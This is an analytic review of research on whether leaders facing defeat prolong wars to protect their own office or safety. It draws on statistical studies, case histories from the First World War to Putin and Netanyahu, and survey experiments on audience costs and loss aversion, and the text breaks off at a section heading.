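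Leaders who were not culpable were freer to negotiate, but a deal with rebels usually means sharing ministries and army commands, which the leader's own colleagues would have to give up. When formal talks were under way and the leader had inherited the war, the same rise in deaths raised the estimated yearly chance of a coup attempt by insiders from 5.2% to 19%. This estimate comes from far fewer cases than the estimate for outsiders, so the two figures do not show that inheriting a war is more dangerous than starting one. But they do cast doubt on Croco's and Prorok's assumption that a successor can make peace at little personal risk.

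Sierra Leone had a coup of each kind within four years. Rebels invaded in March 1991, and President Joseph Momoh's badly equipped army could not drive them back. In April 1992 a group of junior officers under Captain Valentine Strasser overthrew him. Strasser had played no part in the decisions that led to the war, and when it became clear that he could not win, he made peace talks possible. In January 1996 his deputy, Julius Maada Bio, removed him in a disagreement over how to handle the talks, and then restarted them.

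Thyne (2015) found that successful coups during civil wars tend to shorten them. One explanation is that these coups often bring to power people who weren't responsible for the war. That may not be enough to end it, as in Sierra Leone, where the war went on until 2002. Coups may be most likely to succeed when an army is already exhausted and close to making peace, which would make them look more effective at ending wars than they are.

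### Separatist wars and democratic governments

Some studies have found that autocracies fight shorter civil wars than democracies, while others have found no relationship between the type of government and the length of civil wars. Shale Horowitz, in *Why Democracies Fight Longer Ethno-Territorial Wars*, studied 51 wars between 1944 and 2019 in which a government fought rebels who claimed to represent an ethnic group concentrated in one part of the country.

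At any given time, a highly authoritarian government's war was nearly seven times as likely to end as a democracy's, and the war of a government between the two was 2.65 times as likely. These in-between governments therefore fought wars of middling length, whereas Goemans's theory suggests their wars should be the longest. However, Horowitz did not look separately at governments that were losing, and a separatist revolt on the edge of the country may not threaten a leader the way an invading army does.

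Horowitz considered several reasons why autocracies might end these wars sooner. Autocracies may be more ruthless and effective in fighting rebels, or freer to offer concessions. A democratic government that grants self-rule to part of the national homeland may lose votes at the next election, a risk an autocrat does not face. The evidence slightly favoured the explanation based on concessions. In wars that ended by agreement, the advantage of authoritarian governments was about half as large and barely significant.

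The original measure also ignored changes in the type of government during a war, because it used the type recorded the year before the war began. Burma's war with the Karen, an ethnic group in the country's east, lasted from 1949 to 2012 and counted as a democracy's war throughout, although Burma stopped being a democracy in 1962. When Horowitz dropped the years after any such change, the differences between types of government grew.

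These results appear to contradict Weisiger's finding that democratic losers settle sooner, but the two studies cover different decisions. A democracy that loses a war abroad can often bring its troops home without giving up any of its own territory, while settling a separatist war may require it to give some up. If Horowitz is right about voters, fear of losing an election can prolong a war even when the leader has no reason to fear prison.

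### What selection and coding could explain

Croco, Prorok and Weisiger all expected a change of leader to make peace easier. But leaders also change because peace is already likely. A party that has secretly given up on a war may choose a new leader to end it, and so may voters. Timing is another problem, because every war starts with culpable leaders on both sides, and leaders who aren't responsible for it can take office only later, when both sides may be tired of fighting.

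Prorok's models allow for how long each war had lasted. She also used matching, which compares culpable leaders with others in similar circumstances, and reported that the checks supported her main results. Matching can adjust only for circumstances a researcher has measured, and researchers do not usually measure a cabinet's private decision to seek peace. Some wars also continue when neither side has a culpable leader, as the communist insurgency in the Philippines did after the end of 1986 and of 1987.

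Weisiger and Prorok may disagree partly because they studied wars of very different sizes. Every war on Weisiger's list killed at least 1,000 soldiers, and most were over within months. Prorok's sample includes civil conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, which lasted almost nine years on average. In Weisiger's theory, a leader can prolong a war that most people can ignore, so leaders' fears could keep small wars going for decades but have little effect on how long the largest ones last. This explains only part of the disagreement, because Weisiger also expected people to pay more attention to a war in their own country.

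Leaders choose which wars to enter, which distorts the record of their fates and could also hide an effect of mixed regimes on how long wars last. The leader of a mixed regime may enter only wars that he expects to win quickly. The wars he then loses might be unusually short for such a regime, so a comparison with other regimes would understate the danger of gambling.

None of these studies can separate a leader's fear from his convictions. Horowitz used a four-level scale to measure how much each government demanded before it would stop fighting. Each step up the scale cut the chance of an agreement at any given time to about a third and more than tripled the chance of a government victory, although the models for victory were weak overall. Prorok found a similar pattern among culpable leaders, who compromised less and won or lost more decisively. People who start wars or found rebel movements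 probably believe in the cause more strongly than most of their successors, and that alone could make them hold out.

Prorok's main case history, the civil war in Angola, has the same ambiguity. Jonas Savimbi, who founded the rebel movement UNITA, accepted peace agreements in 1991 and 1994, and both collapsed. He refused a government post and stayed away from the capital, where he feared his enemies would kill or imprison him. Government troops killed him in February 2002, and UNITA made peace within two months. His death removed the leader with the most to fear from a settlement, but also the one who most wanted to rule Angola, and UNITA was already close to defeat.

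## Case histories: Germany and Russia in the First World War, the Falklands, and the wars of Putin and Netanyahu

The records of a single war can sometimes show whether a leader fought on out of fear for himself or out of conviction, which statistics on many wars cannot. To count a case as gambling for resurrection, a historian needs evidence that the leader knew the war was going badly, expected to lose his office, freedom or life if he settled, and took a risk that the country's interest did not justify. A leader who thought he was winning was overoptimistic rather than desperate, and one who could have settled safely must have had some other reason to fight on.

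The country's interest is the hardest of these to judge, because it depends on what a settlement was worth. In the earlier example, country A could expect 0.15 from fighting on and 0.20 from a settlement, so fighting on served only its leader. But if there was a 40% chance that the enemy would later break the settlement and take everything, the settlement would be worth only 0.12, and a leader with no personal fears would also fight on. Much of the argument about Germany in the First World War concerns whether its leaders had good reason to distrust a peace.

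### Germany's last card

By the autumn of 1916 German leaders had plenty of evidence that the war was going badly. Their attack on Verdun had failed, Romania had joined the enemy, and the British blockade was causing severe food shortages. Goemans argued that Germany's leaders raised their demands, although a government that learns it is weaker than it thought should lower them. They believed that a peace without gains would bring revolution, or at least the end of the Prussian voting system, which gave the richest taxpayers far more weight than everyone else. They therefore wanted a victory large enough to let them compensate the population and keep their own privileges.

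On 9 January 1917 Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chief advisers approved unrestricted submarine warfare. Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the naval staff, had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted the plan. He called it Germany's "last card" but gave way to the generals. The United States declared war in April. The submarines roughly met Holtzendorff's target from February to June, but Britain organised convoys and fought on.

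Bethmann Hollweg's remark suggests a gamble, but Admiral Holtzendorff used his calculation to promise an almost certain victory. Anyone who believed him misjudged the odds rather than knowingly gambling. The chancellor had the most doubts, but he was also much easier to dismiss than the popular generals who wanted the campaign, and he lost his post that July. A model with a single leader leaves out this kind of pressure, in which a doubtful politician accepts a risky plan because its supporters are stronger than he is.

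There is better evidence that Germany's leaders and voters wanted different things. In July 1917 a majority of the Reichstag, the parliament elected by adult men, passed a resolution calling for a peace without forced annexations, but it had no power to make the government seek such a peace.

The offensives of 1918 come closer to a gamble for resurrection. Germany had just forced Russia out of the war and could have offered to give up Belgium while its army in the west was at its strongest. Instead Erich Ludendorff, the general who by then largely directed the war, attacked on 21 March. Prince Max of Baden, who became chancellor that October, recalled that when he asked Ludendorff what would happen if the offensive failed, Ludendorff replied that Germany would have to perish. Someone who sees so little difference between compromise and destruction will accept very poor odds, although Ludendorff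 was talking about Germany's fate, not his own.

In the attacks, Germany lost hundreds of thousands of men it could not replace. On 29 September Ludendorff told the Kaiser that Germany needed an armistice, and he wanted the parties in the Reichstag to join the government and take responsibility for it. Shifting responsibility for a defeat is another way for an endangered leader to protect himself, and the formal models leave it out. It worked rather well for Ludendorff and his superior, Paul von Hindenburg. Ludendorff fled to Sweden but came back within months, and Hindenburg won the presidency in 1925. The Kaiser lived in exile until his death. In 1921 right-wing assassins killed Matthias Erzberger, who had promoted the Reichstag's peace resolution and then signed the armistice.

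### Did Germany have reason to distrust a peace?

Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) explains German conduct mainly through the commitment problem. Reiter argues that German leaders wanted lasting control of Belgium because they did not trust Britain and France to stay out of it in a future war, and an enemy army there would have threatened Germany's main industrial region. Weisiger counts the First World War among the long, intense wars he attributes to commitment problems. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia would soon be too strong to resist.

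The timing of the 1918 offensives counts against the part of this explanation that concerns Russia. In March 1918 Russia signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk and gave up most of its western territories. If fear of Russia had kept Germany fighting, its leaders should then have been readier to compromise than at any time since 1914. But American troops were now arriving in France, and this was another shift in power against Germany that gave it a military reason to attack before they came in strength. It also gave Germany a reason to offer better terms while it still had the advantage. Whether refusing to do so was reckless depends largely on how much Belgium mattered to Germany's future security.

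Goemans's explanation has its own problem with dates. Bethmann Hollweg's programme of September 1914, drawn up when he expected a quick victory, already called for a dependent Belgium and German economic dominance of central Europe. Some of the demands of 1917 were therefore old ambitions, not a response to failure. Fear of revolution may explain why German leaders kept those demands despite so much bad news, but so may distrust of the enemy. Even private minutes do not fully settle which motive mattered, because a minister who wanted Belgium for domestic reasons would probably still have argued for it on grounds of national security.

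### Russia under the tsar and after him

Tsarist Russia also fits Goemans's description of a mixed regime. It had an elected parliament, the Duma, but the tsar chose the ministers and the electoral law gave most of the population little influence. In 1915 the army lost Poland and suffered enormous casualties. Germany approached Russia several times about a separate peace, but Nicholas II refused.

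Peace would have been dangerous for Nicholas. Many Russians already suspected his German-born wife of working for the enemy, and in November 1916 the liberal leader Pavel Milyukov asked the Duma whether the government's failures were stupidity or treason. A separate peace would have looked like treason. But defeat was dangerous too. Pyotr Durnovo, a former interior minister, had warned Nicholas before the war that losing to Germany would lead to social revolution.

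Nicholas did not behave like someone trying to protect himself. In September 1915 he took personal command of the army, although most of his ministers begged him not to, partly because people would then blame him for every defeat. He also took seriously his promise to Britain and France not to make a separate peace. There was also a strategic case for keeping it, since a Germany that had beaten France could have turned on an isolated Russia. His generals pressed him to abdicate in March 1917, and the Bolsheviks shot him in July 1918. He clearly had a great deal to fear, but his death is not evidence that fear had kept him in the war.

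The actions of the Provisional Government that replaced the tsar fit poorly with the view that new leaders find it easier to make peace. The government had not started the war, yet its war minister, Alexander Kerensky, ordered a new offensive in the summer of 1917, hoping to restore discipline in the army and Russia's standing with its allies. The offensive collapsed within weeks. Kerensky fled when the Bolsheviks seized power that autumn, and spent most of his remaining life abroad.

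Vladimir Lenin then made the peace the others had refused. Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, Russia gave up territory containing about a third of the old empire's population. Lenin argued that a renewed war would destroy the new government, and his colleagues accepted the treaty only after he threatened to resign. This amounts to a private deal, though many Russian soldiers and peasants also wanted peace on almost any terms. Lenin had at least as much to fear from losing power as Kerensky did, but he thought peace gave him a better chance of keeping it.

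### Argentina's junta in 1982

The officers who ruled Argentina had taken power in 1976 and killed or "disappeared" as many as 30,000 people. By 1981 the economy was failing and the armed forces were divided. General Leopoldo Galtieri became president in December, and the main political parties soon united to demand civilian rule. The new junta's main goal for 1982 was sovereignty over the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina had long claimed. According to several sources cited by Weisiger, Galtieri hoped to win an election once military rule ended, so ambition probably mattered as well as fear.

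Weisiger shows that the junta decided to invade before the large union protests that began on 30 March, which contradicts the popular account that it invaded to distract attention from them. The junta had ordered invasion plans on 5 January, gave the order to invade on 26 March and sent the fleet two days later. It had meant to wait until later in the year, but a dispute over South Georgia, another British island, made it fear that Britain would soon send reinforcements.

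The junta also thought the risk was small. Britain kept fewer than 50 marines on the islands and had decided to withdraw its only armed ship in the area. The Argentines had no military plans beyond the landing, and began sending soldiers home almost as soon as they had taken the islands. Galtieri later said he had thought a British response "scarcely possible and totally improbable". Political trouble made the junta willing to take a risk that earlier governments had refused, but the invasion was not a desperate gamble with little chance of success.

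The junta's position changed once a British task force was on its way. The invasion had been hugely popular, and the junta now depended on keeping the islands. It offered Britain face-saving concessions but would not give up eventual sovereignty. Weisiger quotes a description of this policy as a "desperate gamble" that still offered the only prospect of success. Even then, Argentine commanders believed Britain could not retake the islands, partly because they wrongly thought they had already driven off a landing. After British troops landed on 21 May, the junta hoped only to hold out long enough to negotiate, but it still would not concede sovereignty.

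The clearest evidence comes from after the battle. Argentina's garrison surrendered on 14 June, but for several days the junta refused to recognise the British ceasefire. Days before the surrender, Galtieri had compared losing the islands to Dunkirk, the 1940 evacuation after which Britain fought on. After the surrender, he called a crowd to the main square in Buenos Aires to support a longer struggle. The crowd chanted that the chiefs had sold out the boys who died, and the junta broke up the rally by force. The armed services were blaming each other. Officers who had played no part in the war took over, and the fighting ended.

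Weisiger argues that the episode shows how quickly others stop a leader who is fighting for his own sake. Argentina could have gone on attacking from the air, and American officials worried that it would. Galtieri had nothing left to gain from peace, but no one would follow his orders any longer. Still, the war was short partly because it was fought over islands, where Britain could capture the whole garrison at once. Galtieri also shared power with other senior officers, so he was easier to remove than a strongman.

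The members of the junta did have reason to fear losing power, though punishment came slowly. In September 1983 the outgoing military government granted itself an amnesty, which the newly elected Congress annulled that December. A civilian court acquitted Galtieri in 1985 of crimes against the regime's opponents. The following year a military court sentenced him to 12 years in prison for his conduct of the war and convicted the navy and air force commanders who had served with him. President Carlos Menem pardoned all three in 1989. Archigos counts only punishments within a year of leaving office, so it leaves out the 1986 sentences.

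Weisiger compares the Falklands War with France's war against Turkish nationalists over Cilicia, a region of little value in southern Anatolia. The French war ran from 1919 to 1921, much longer than the Falklands War, because hardly anyone in France was paying attention to it. A colonial lobby of fewer than 10,000 people had pushed France into the war and played down both the resistance and the cost. The lobbyists' lives and offices were not at stake, and France withdrew once the failure had become too expensive to hide.

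### Whether Putin could survive a peace

Russia's war in Ukraine is a hard case for Weisiger's claim that a war serving only its leader cannot be both long and intense. By December 2026 the fighting had lasted almost five years, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's War of Self-Destruction* cites an estimate of nearly 1.2 million Russian casualties by the end of 2025. Either Vladimir Putin has reasons to fight beyond his own interests, which enough powerful Russians share, or he has avoided the constraints that stopped Galtieri.

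Many Western officials and analysts have argued that Putin cannot risk ending the war without a victory. Keith Kellogg, President Trump's first envoy for Ukraine, thought that Putin might want a way out but could not bring himself to take it. In *Putin's Political Longevity*, published in 2026 by the British defence institute RUSI, David Roche called Putin "cornered" and warned that he might escalate against Europe out of desperation. Roche scored Russia from 0 to 10 on economic stress, divisions in the elite and events that might trigger a change of leader. His weighted score for the three combined rose from about 5.5 in mid-2025 to 6.5 a year later. The scores are Roche's own judgements, and he did not think a change of leader was imminent. Even if Putin's risk of removal has risen, that is not evidence that peace would raise it further.

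Omelicheva (2026), in *Putin Is Not Trapped*, argued that people who claim a bad peace would bring Putin down rarely explain how. Russia's officials and business owners depend on the state for their wealth, watch one another and can't be sure of keeping their property under a successor. The security services survived the 2023 mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group without splitting. The government has recruited heavily in poorer regions and sheltered the big cities, much as the French colonial lobby kept its war out of public view. Omelicheva thinks Putin's rule depends on money, a united elite and reliable security forces rather than victory, and that he benefits when Western governments believe he needs to win.

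Omelicheva also drew on Russian history. Defeat by Japan in 1905 caused unrest but did not overthrow the tsar, and Stalin survived the humiliating Winter War against Finland. The monarchy fell in 1917 only after military failure had combined with economic breakdown and a divided elite. These examples show that a Russian ruler can survive failure, but not that Putin believes he would, and the gambling theory depends on his beliefs. The regime could also survive without Putin, since the people around him might remove him to save it.

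Baev (2026), in *Deadlocked war subtly changes to Russia's detriment*, reads Putin as worrying less about the regime than about his personal safety. In this reading, Putin delays because he is equally afraid of taking responsibility for ending the war, which would remind people who started it, and of being seen to block peace. Two weeks earlier, in *Putin's war calculus keeps oscillating as spring offensive stumbles* (2026), Baev had suggested that Putin was hoping for some turn in world events to rescue an unwinnable war. This gamble is more passive than Ludendorff's, because Putin takes no new risk on the battlefield but keeps accepting the war's losses in the hope that his luck will change. Baev inferred all this from Putin's conduct, without access to his private deliberations.

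Events since then have not settled the argument. Russia's advance slowed sharply, and in April 2026 its forces lost a net 116 square kilometres, their first such loss since August 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026). That month Putin told Trump that Russia was pushing Ukraine back, which the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 29, 2026* (2026) treated as deliberate deception. But Culverwell's *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* (2026) reports that in December the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, thought the war was close to a stalemate and said that Putin was getting a much rosier picture. If Putin is lying, he may know that the war is going badly and be gambling, but if his officials are misleading him, he is closer to Galtieri, who was wrongly confident in April 1982.

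Ratcliffe also expected Putin to consider diplomacy if the winter campaign failed, which assumes that Putin can still respond to bad news. Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November produced no breakthrough, and by early December the two sides had no date for another round (Fenbert 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). Ukraine had offered a ceasefire along the current front line, while Russia still demanded parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that it had failed to capture. If the winter campaign fails and Putin keeps to this demand without a better plan for winning, the case that he is gambling for resurrection will be stronger.

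Putin describes the war as a commitment problem. In October he said that talks should cover security guarantees for both countries and for Europe as a whole, according to Reuters' *Putin Says Renewed Peace Talks Must Focus on Security* (2026). A leader who feared for himself would have good reason to say the same. Russian public opinion is only slightly better evidence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites surveys in which the share of Russians who thought that people around them opposed the war rose from 39% in May 2023 to 55% in October 2025. Censorship makes such polls unreliable, but if the shift is real, the war has outlasted much of its support. That suggests Putin can continue an unpopular war, whatever his reason.

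### Netanyahu's trial, his coalition and his wars

Benjamin Netanyahu has been on trial since 2020 for bribery, fraud and breach of trust, so unlike most democratic leaders, he had reason to fear prison as well as losing an election. His critics argue that he prolonged the war in Gaza, and later attacked Iran, to stay in power. Israel and the United States killed Iran's supreme leader in the first strikes of their campaign. Shortly afterwards, in March 2026, Yossi Mekelberg wrote in Chatham House's *Netanyahu's biggest gamble* (2026) that Netanyahu had bet on the war to improve his chances of political survival.

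The threat that peace posed to Netanyahu's government is documented. Itamar Ben-Gvir, the far-right national security minister, took his party out of the coalition in January 2025 over a ceasefire in Gaza. He returned in March, when Israel resumed the fighting, shortly before a budget vote that the government had to win to avoid an early election. Netanyahu gained from the return to war, but we can only infer whether he would have kept to the ceasefire if his majority had been safe. On a similar point, Mekelberg wrote only that "one suspects" domestic pressure had made Netanyahu unwilling to turn military success into diplomatic agreements.

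The security explanation is strong, particularly for Iran. Mekelberg himself wrote that the vast majority of Israelis saw Iran as a threat to their country's existence and that most thought only force could deal with it. Yair Lapid, the opposition leader, immediately endorsed the aim of changing Iran's regime. A prime minister who was not on trial and had a secure majority might therefore have made the same decision. In Gaza, the war began with Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, which any Israeli government would have answered with force. The dispute over Netanyahu's motives there mainly concerns how long the war went on and which ceasefire terms he refused.

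Israel was also not losing in the usual military sense. It had badly weakened Hamas, Hezbollah and other allies of Iran. But Netanyahu's own standing had suffered from the failure to prevent the October attack. If he did prolong wars for his own sake, he was not trying to rescue a losing army. The war in Iran would be closer to a diversionary war, though against an enemy that most of the public already wanted to fight.

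Netanyahu and his supporters see the prosecution as a political campaign against an innocent man, and this view gained support in November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu vindicated by trial* reported that the judges had advised prosecutors to consider dropping the charges in the most serious case, which concerned favours to a telecoms company in return for good press coverage. The judges also saw no apparent crime in a second case and urged an agreement in the third, about gifts. These were recommendations, and the charges still stood. Nor do they settle his motive, because an innocent defendant can also fear prison, and in 2024 or 2025 Netanyahu could not have known what the judges would say.

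If the war in Iran was meant to win Netanyahu the election, it did not clearly succeed. On 27 October 2026 his bloc won 53 of the 120 seats, eight short of a majority. The bloc of his main rival, Gadi Eisenkot, a former head of the armed forces, had 48 seats by the Jerusalem Post's count and 47 according to Lubell's *Israel's Eisenkot faces deadline in bid to end Netanyahu era* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Israel's Eisenkot says he can unseat Netanyahu after down-to-wire talks* (2026) reported that on 6 December Eisenkot told Israel's president he would present a government to replace Netanyahu's. Parliament had a week to approve it, and Eisenkot was still working to prevent defections.

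Netanyahu's conduct after the judges' statement shows how hard it is to infer a motive. The Jerusalem Post expected the good news to make him more determined to serve first if he and Eisenkot took turns as prime minister. The next day, Euronews' *Netanyahu willing to let Eisenkot serve first as PM in unity government* (2026) reported that he would let Eisenkot go first. Perhaps he felt able to step aside because he had less to fear from the court, or perhaps he was also running out of ways to stay in government. Eisenkot signalled that there would be no unity government, according to The Irish Times' *Eisenkot signals no Israeli unity government after Netanyahu meeting* (2026).

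### Reading a leader's motives from a single war

A case history can rule out some explanations. The dates of the Argentine orders rule out the claim that union protests prompted the Falklands invasion. The Iran war was popular among Netanyahu's opponents, which rules out the idea that only an endangered prime minister would have wanted it. Private records can also show that a leader doubted his own public claims. Historians have such records for Germany in 1917 but not yet for Putin or Netanyahu, and people writing about those two leaders now mostly infer their motives from who benefited.

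Comparing a leader with his successor does not isolate the effect of fear either. Kerensky and Lenin governed the same exhausted country within months of each other, but they disagreed about much more than their own safety.

A leader can also have several motives at once. Ludendorff could believe that Germany needed Belgium, fear revolution and want to save his reputation, and he did not have to decide which mattered most because all three were reasons to launch an offensive. Historians cannot tell with certainty from his papers what he would have done if one of these motives had been missing.

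The choice of cases also adds bias, because researchers looking for gambles tend to study long or disastrous wars, where they are most likely to find a desperate leader. A frightened ruler who accepted a poor settlement after three months gets much less attention, even though his decision is just as relevant to whether fear makes leaders fight on. Lenin's peace is an exception because it is famous enough to attract study.

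## Experiments: do people punish leaders for losing, and do losses alone make leaders reckless

Experimenters can give two groups of people the same story with one detail changed, whereas historians cannot rerun Germany's decisions of 1918 without Ludendorff's fear of revolution. Researchers have used this method to test two assumptions behind gambling for resurrection: that the public punishes leaders who retreat or lose, and that leaders gamble because they fear for their position. People with no position to protect also take risks to avoid a loss, so leaders' gambling may not need a political explanation.

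### The price of backing down

Most of the survey experiments measure audience costs, the support a leader loses by making a threat abroad and then backing down. These costs are hard to measure from historical cases, because leaders who expect to lose a lot of support by backing down will avoid making empty threats. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) therefore presented American respondents with an invented crisis in which one country had invaded another. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to send troops and then did not. The empty threat reduced his support under a wide range of conditions, especially among politically active citizens. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% objected to the president saying one thing and doing another.

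Tomz also found that people punished the president more for backing out once American forces had started fighting, which is the part of the experiment closest to withdrawing from a war. A show of force alone made no clear difference.

In two survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, Trager and Lynn Vavreck measured approval of presidents who stayed out of a crisis, won a concession, backed down, won a war or lost one. People liked a concession best. But backing down could be so unpopular that a president would keep more support by fighting a war he was certain to lose. Such a president would be choosing the failure that voters dislike less, rather than gambling on a win.

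The president lost more support when he backed down from a specific threat than from a vague one. Trager and Vavreck contrasted George H. W. Bush's statement that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand" with John F. Kennedy's televised promise to turn back any ship carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. Kennedy would have found it harder than Bush to explain a retreat. A leader who promises total victory early in a war may likewise make a later compromise more dangerous for himself.

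The terms of a settlement also affect a leader's popularity. Trager's *A Preference for War* reports another survey experiment, in which a leader was sometimes most popular when the two sides split the disputed good equally. If voters judge a peace by whether it looks fair, a losing leader may lose support even for accepting a deal that is better than refusing. In the earlier example, Country A does better to accept 0.20 of the territory, but its voters may still think that half would be fair.

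### Broken promises, belligerence or incompetence

How a leader can protect himself depends on why people disapprove. If they dislike broken promises, he can carry out his threat, even if that does the country great harm. If they dislike failure, he needs a success. If they object to the threat itself, fighting on will not win back their approval, because he has already made the threat.

In 2016 Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger published an experiment that separated people's dislike of inconsistency from their dislike of belligerence. They compared a president who stayed out, one who threatened and used force, and one who threatened and backed down. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated the experiment in seven democracies in early 2023, with about 2,000 people per comparison in each country. The table shows the differences in approval on a seven-point scale.

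| Country | Used force, compared with staying out | Backed down, compared with using force | Backed down, compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
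| All seven | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

The last column is the usual measure of audience costs. It is negative everywhere, so the basic finding is not limited to Americans. The average effect is about a third of a standard deviation and is less than half the 1.36 points in the original American experiment.

The middle column is more useful for a leader who has already made a threat, because staying out is no longer an option. Israelis and Nigerians disapproved of an empty threat roughly equally, but for different reasons. Israelis disliked the threat from the start and cared little whether the leader carried it out. Nigerians strongly approved of using force and were very disappointed when the leader did not follow through. An Israeli leader in this imaginary crisis would gain only 0.20 points by going ahead, compared with almost two points for a Nigerian leader.

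Reactions to belligerence also depended on how hawkish respondents were. Across the whole sample, the most dovish respondents marked a leader down by about half a point for using force, and the most hawkish marked him up by about 0.9 points. Hawks also punished backing down more. A leader whose supporters are mostly hawks therefore has more reason to press on than national polls would suggest. Reactions can also change over time. Americans punished belligerence in the original experiment but rewarded it in 2023, perhaps because the war in Ukraine had made helping an invaded country more popular.

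In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), Nomikos argued that researchers running such experiments mistake a dislike of incompetence for a dislike of inconsistency. People who read that a president backed down may conclude that he misjudged the enemy or mishandled the crisis. In experiments with Nicholas Sambanis, Nomikos found that perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. Americans also disapproved when a *foreign* leader made an empty threat, although this did no harm to America's reputation. That result counts against the idea that voters are defending their country's reputation, but people may simply dislike politicians from any country who break their word.

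Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about incompetence. They divided about 2,200 Americans into six groups and found that a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it lost support, though less than one who backed out of a threat. In both cases, worries about whether anyone would believe future American promises explained much of the disapproval, while judgements of the president's competence explained less.

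The two teams agree more closely on how a leader can limit the damage. Nomikos and Sambanis told some respondents that the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed, and told others that the advisers did not. This changed how much support the president lost by backing down. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, some presidents explained that new information had changed their minds. The explanation reduced the punishment, and respondents rewarded a president who gave it when backing out of a threat. Voters in Downs and Rocke's model punish failure because they cannot see what the executive knows. These respondents were willing to take an explanation into account, which suggests that a leader who learns a war is going badly may be able to end it at less political risk than the model implies. But the imaginary president had not lost thousands of soldiers, and he had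 no opponents telling voters that he was making excuses.

### Could a successor withdraw more cheaply?

If voters mainly punish broken promises, a new leader who never promised victory should face less punishment for withdrawing. Croco's historical finding that domestic audiences spare leaders who are not culpable is consistent with this.

Experiments on reputation suggest that a successor inherits part of his country's reputation. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* reports a survey experiment in which respondents judged how determined a new leader was. Of the background factors, only the country's existing reputation and its interest in the dispute mattered consistently, in combination with what the new leader said and did. A successor may therefore feel he must prove his resolve before he can negotiate. But seeming weak to observers is different from losing voters'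 support. A direct test of voters' reactions would describe the same withdrawal from the same losing war and vary only whether the leader had started it.

### Survey respondents are not coup plotters

The surveys test whether voters might remove a leader. They provide very little evidence about the exile, prison or death that Goemans thought made leaders of mixed regimes fight on. The seven countries in the 2023 experiment were all democracies, where leaders who lose office are usually safe. An officer deciding whether to join a coup has to guess whether other officers will join him, and could end up in the cabinet or be executed. Survey respondents face no such risk when they lower a president's rating from five to four.

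Even in democracies, a leader whose approval falls may not lose his job, since voters may care more about other issues by the next election. But respondents in the experiments give their opinion minutes after reading about the crisis, before other issues can distract them.

Some respondents also read the scenarios less abstractly than researchers intend. In *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* (2023), which covered Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine, about 20% of respondents pictured a particular country even though the survey was designed to discourage this. Some of their answers may reflect what they think of Russia or the United States.

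### Taking risks to avoid a loss

In prospect theory, published by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they have or expected to have. Each additional loss hurts less than the one before, so people who face a certain loss will often accept poor odds for a chance of avoiding it. In one of their questions, 92% of people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble's average loss was 3,200. When the same sums were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000.

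The theory can explain why a leader with no personal fears might refuse to settle. Suppose country A's leader regards the whole disputed territory as already his country's, and feels a loss in proportion to its square root. Accepting a settlement that gives him 0.20 of the territory means losing 0.80, which feels like 0.89. If he fights on, he loses 0.05 to the fighting whatever happens, with a one in five chance of winning all the territory and a four in five chance of losing it all. His average loss from fighting is larger than from settling, at 0.85, but the loss he feels is smaller on average, at 0.86, so he fights. If he had thought of the territory as the enemy's, 0.20 would have looked like a gain and he would have taken it.

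Voters may also judge outcomes against a reference point. In Acharya and Grillo's model, from *A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs*, a leader who challenges another country can raise voters' hopes, and backing down then disappoints them. He might lose little support for the same retreat if he had kept their expectations low. This effect comes from the voters' psychology, and the leader may still be calculating rationally.

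The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to put more into a project because one has already put in a great deal that cannot be recovered. One explanation is that people do not want to admit, even to themselves, that the original decision was wrong. This reluctance should affect the person who made the decision more than a successor. Croco and Prorok explained the conduct of culpable leaders by their fear of punishment, but reluctance to admit a mistake would also make the leader who started a war slower to end it.

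Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, tested whether a threat to people's status makes them invest more in a failing course of action. His subjects included senior officials and military officers on an executive course at Harvard, along with comparable people who were not enrolled. He made some of them think about losing status before an investment task, and they kept putting more into the failing option than the others did. Having power reduced the effect, which is some reason to doubt that heads of state are especially prone to it.

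A book chapter also called *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* describes two kinds of task used in the work on status. One is a hypothetical investment decision that repeats an earlier sunk-cost experiment. The other is an "Island Game", designed to measure what people do rather than what they say they would do. Neither task puts the player's career at risk, so people can escalate without fear of losing office. But the results do not fully separate psychology from self-interest, because status is useful to a politician and a leader who loses face may well lose supporters.

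Other researchers gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more likely than ordinary citizens to escalate when they had sunk costs. This seems to conflict with Renshon's finding that power protects people, although he studied the effect of a threat to status, not sunk costs in general. Politicians may also have learned from their careers that admitting a mistake harms them, and so avoided admitting one even in a task where this didn't help them.

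### What a promise of safety would reveal

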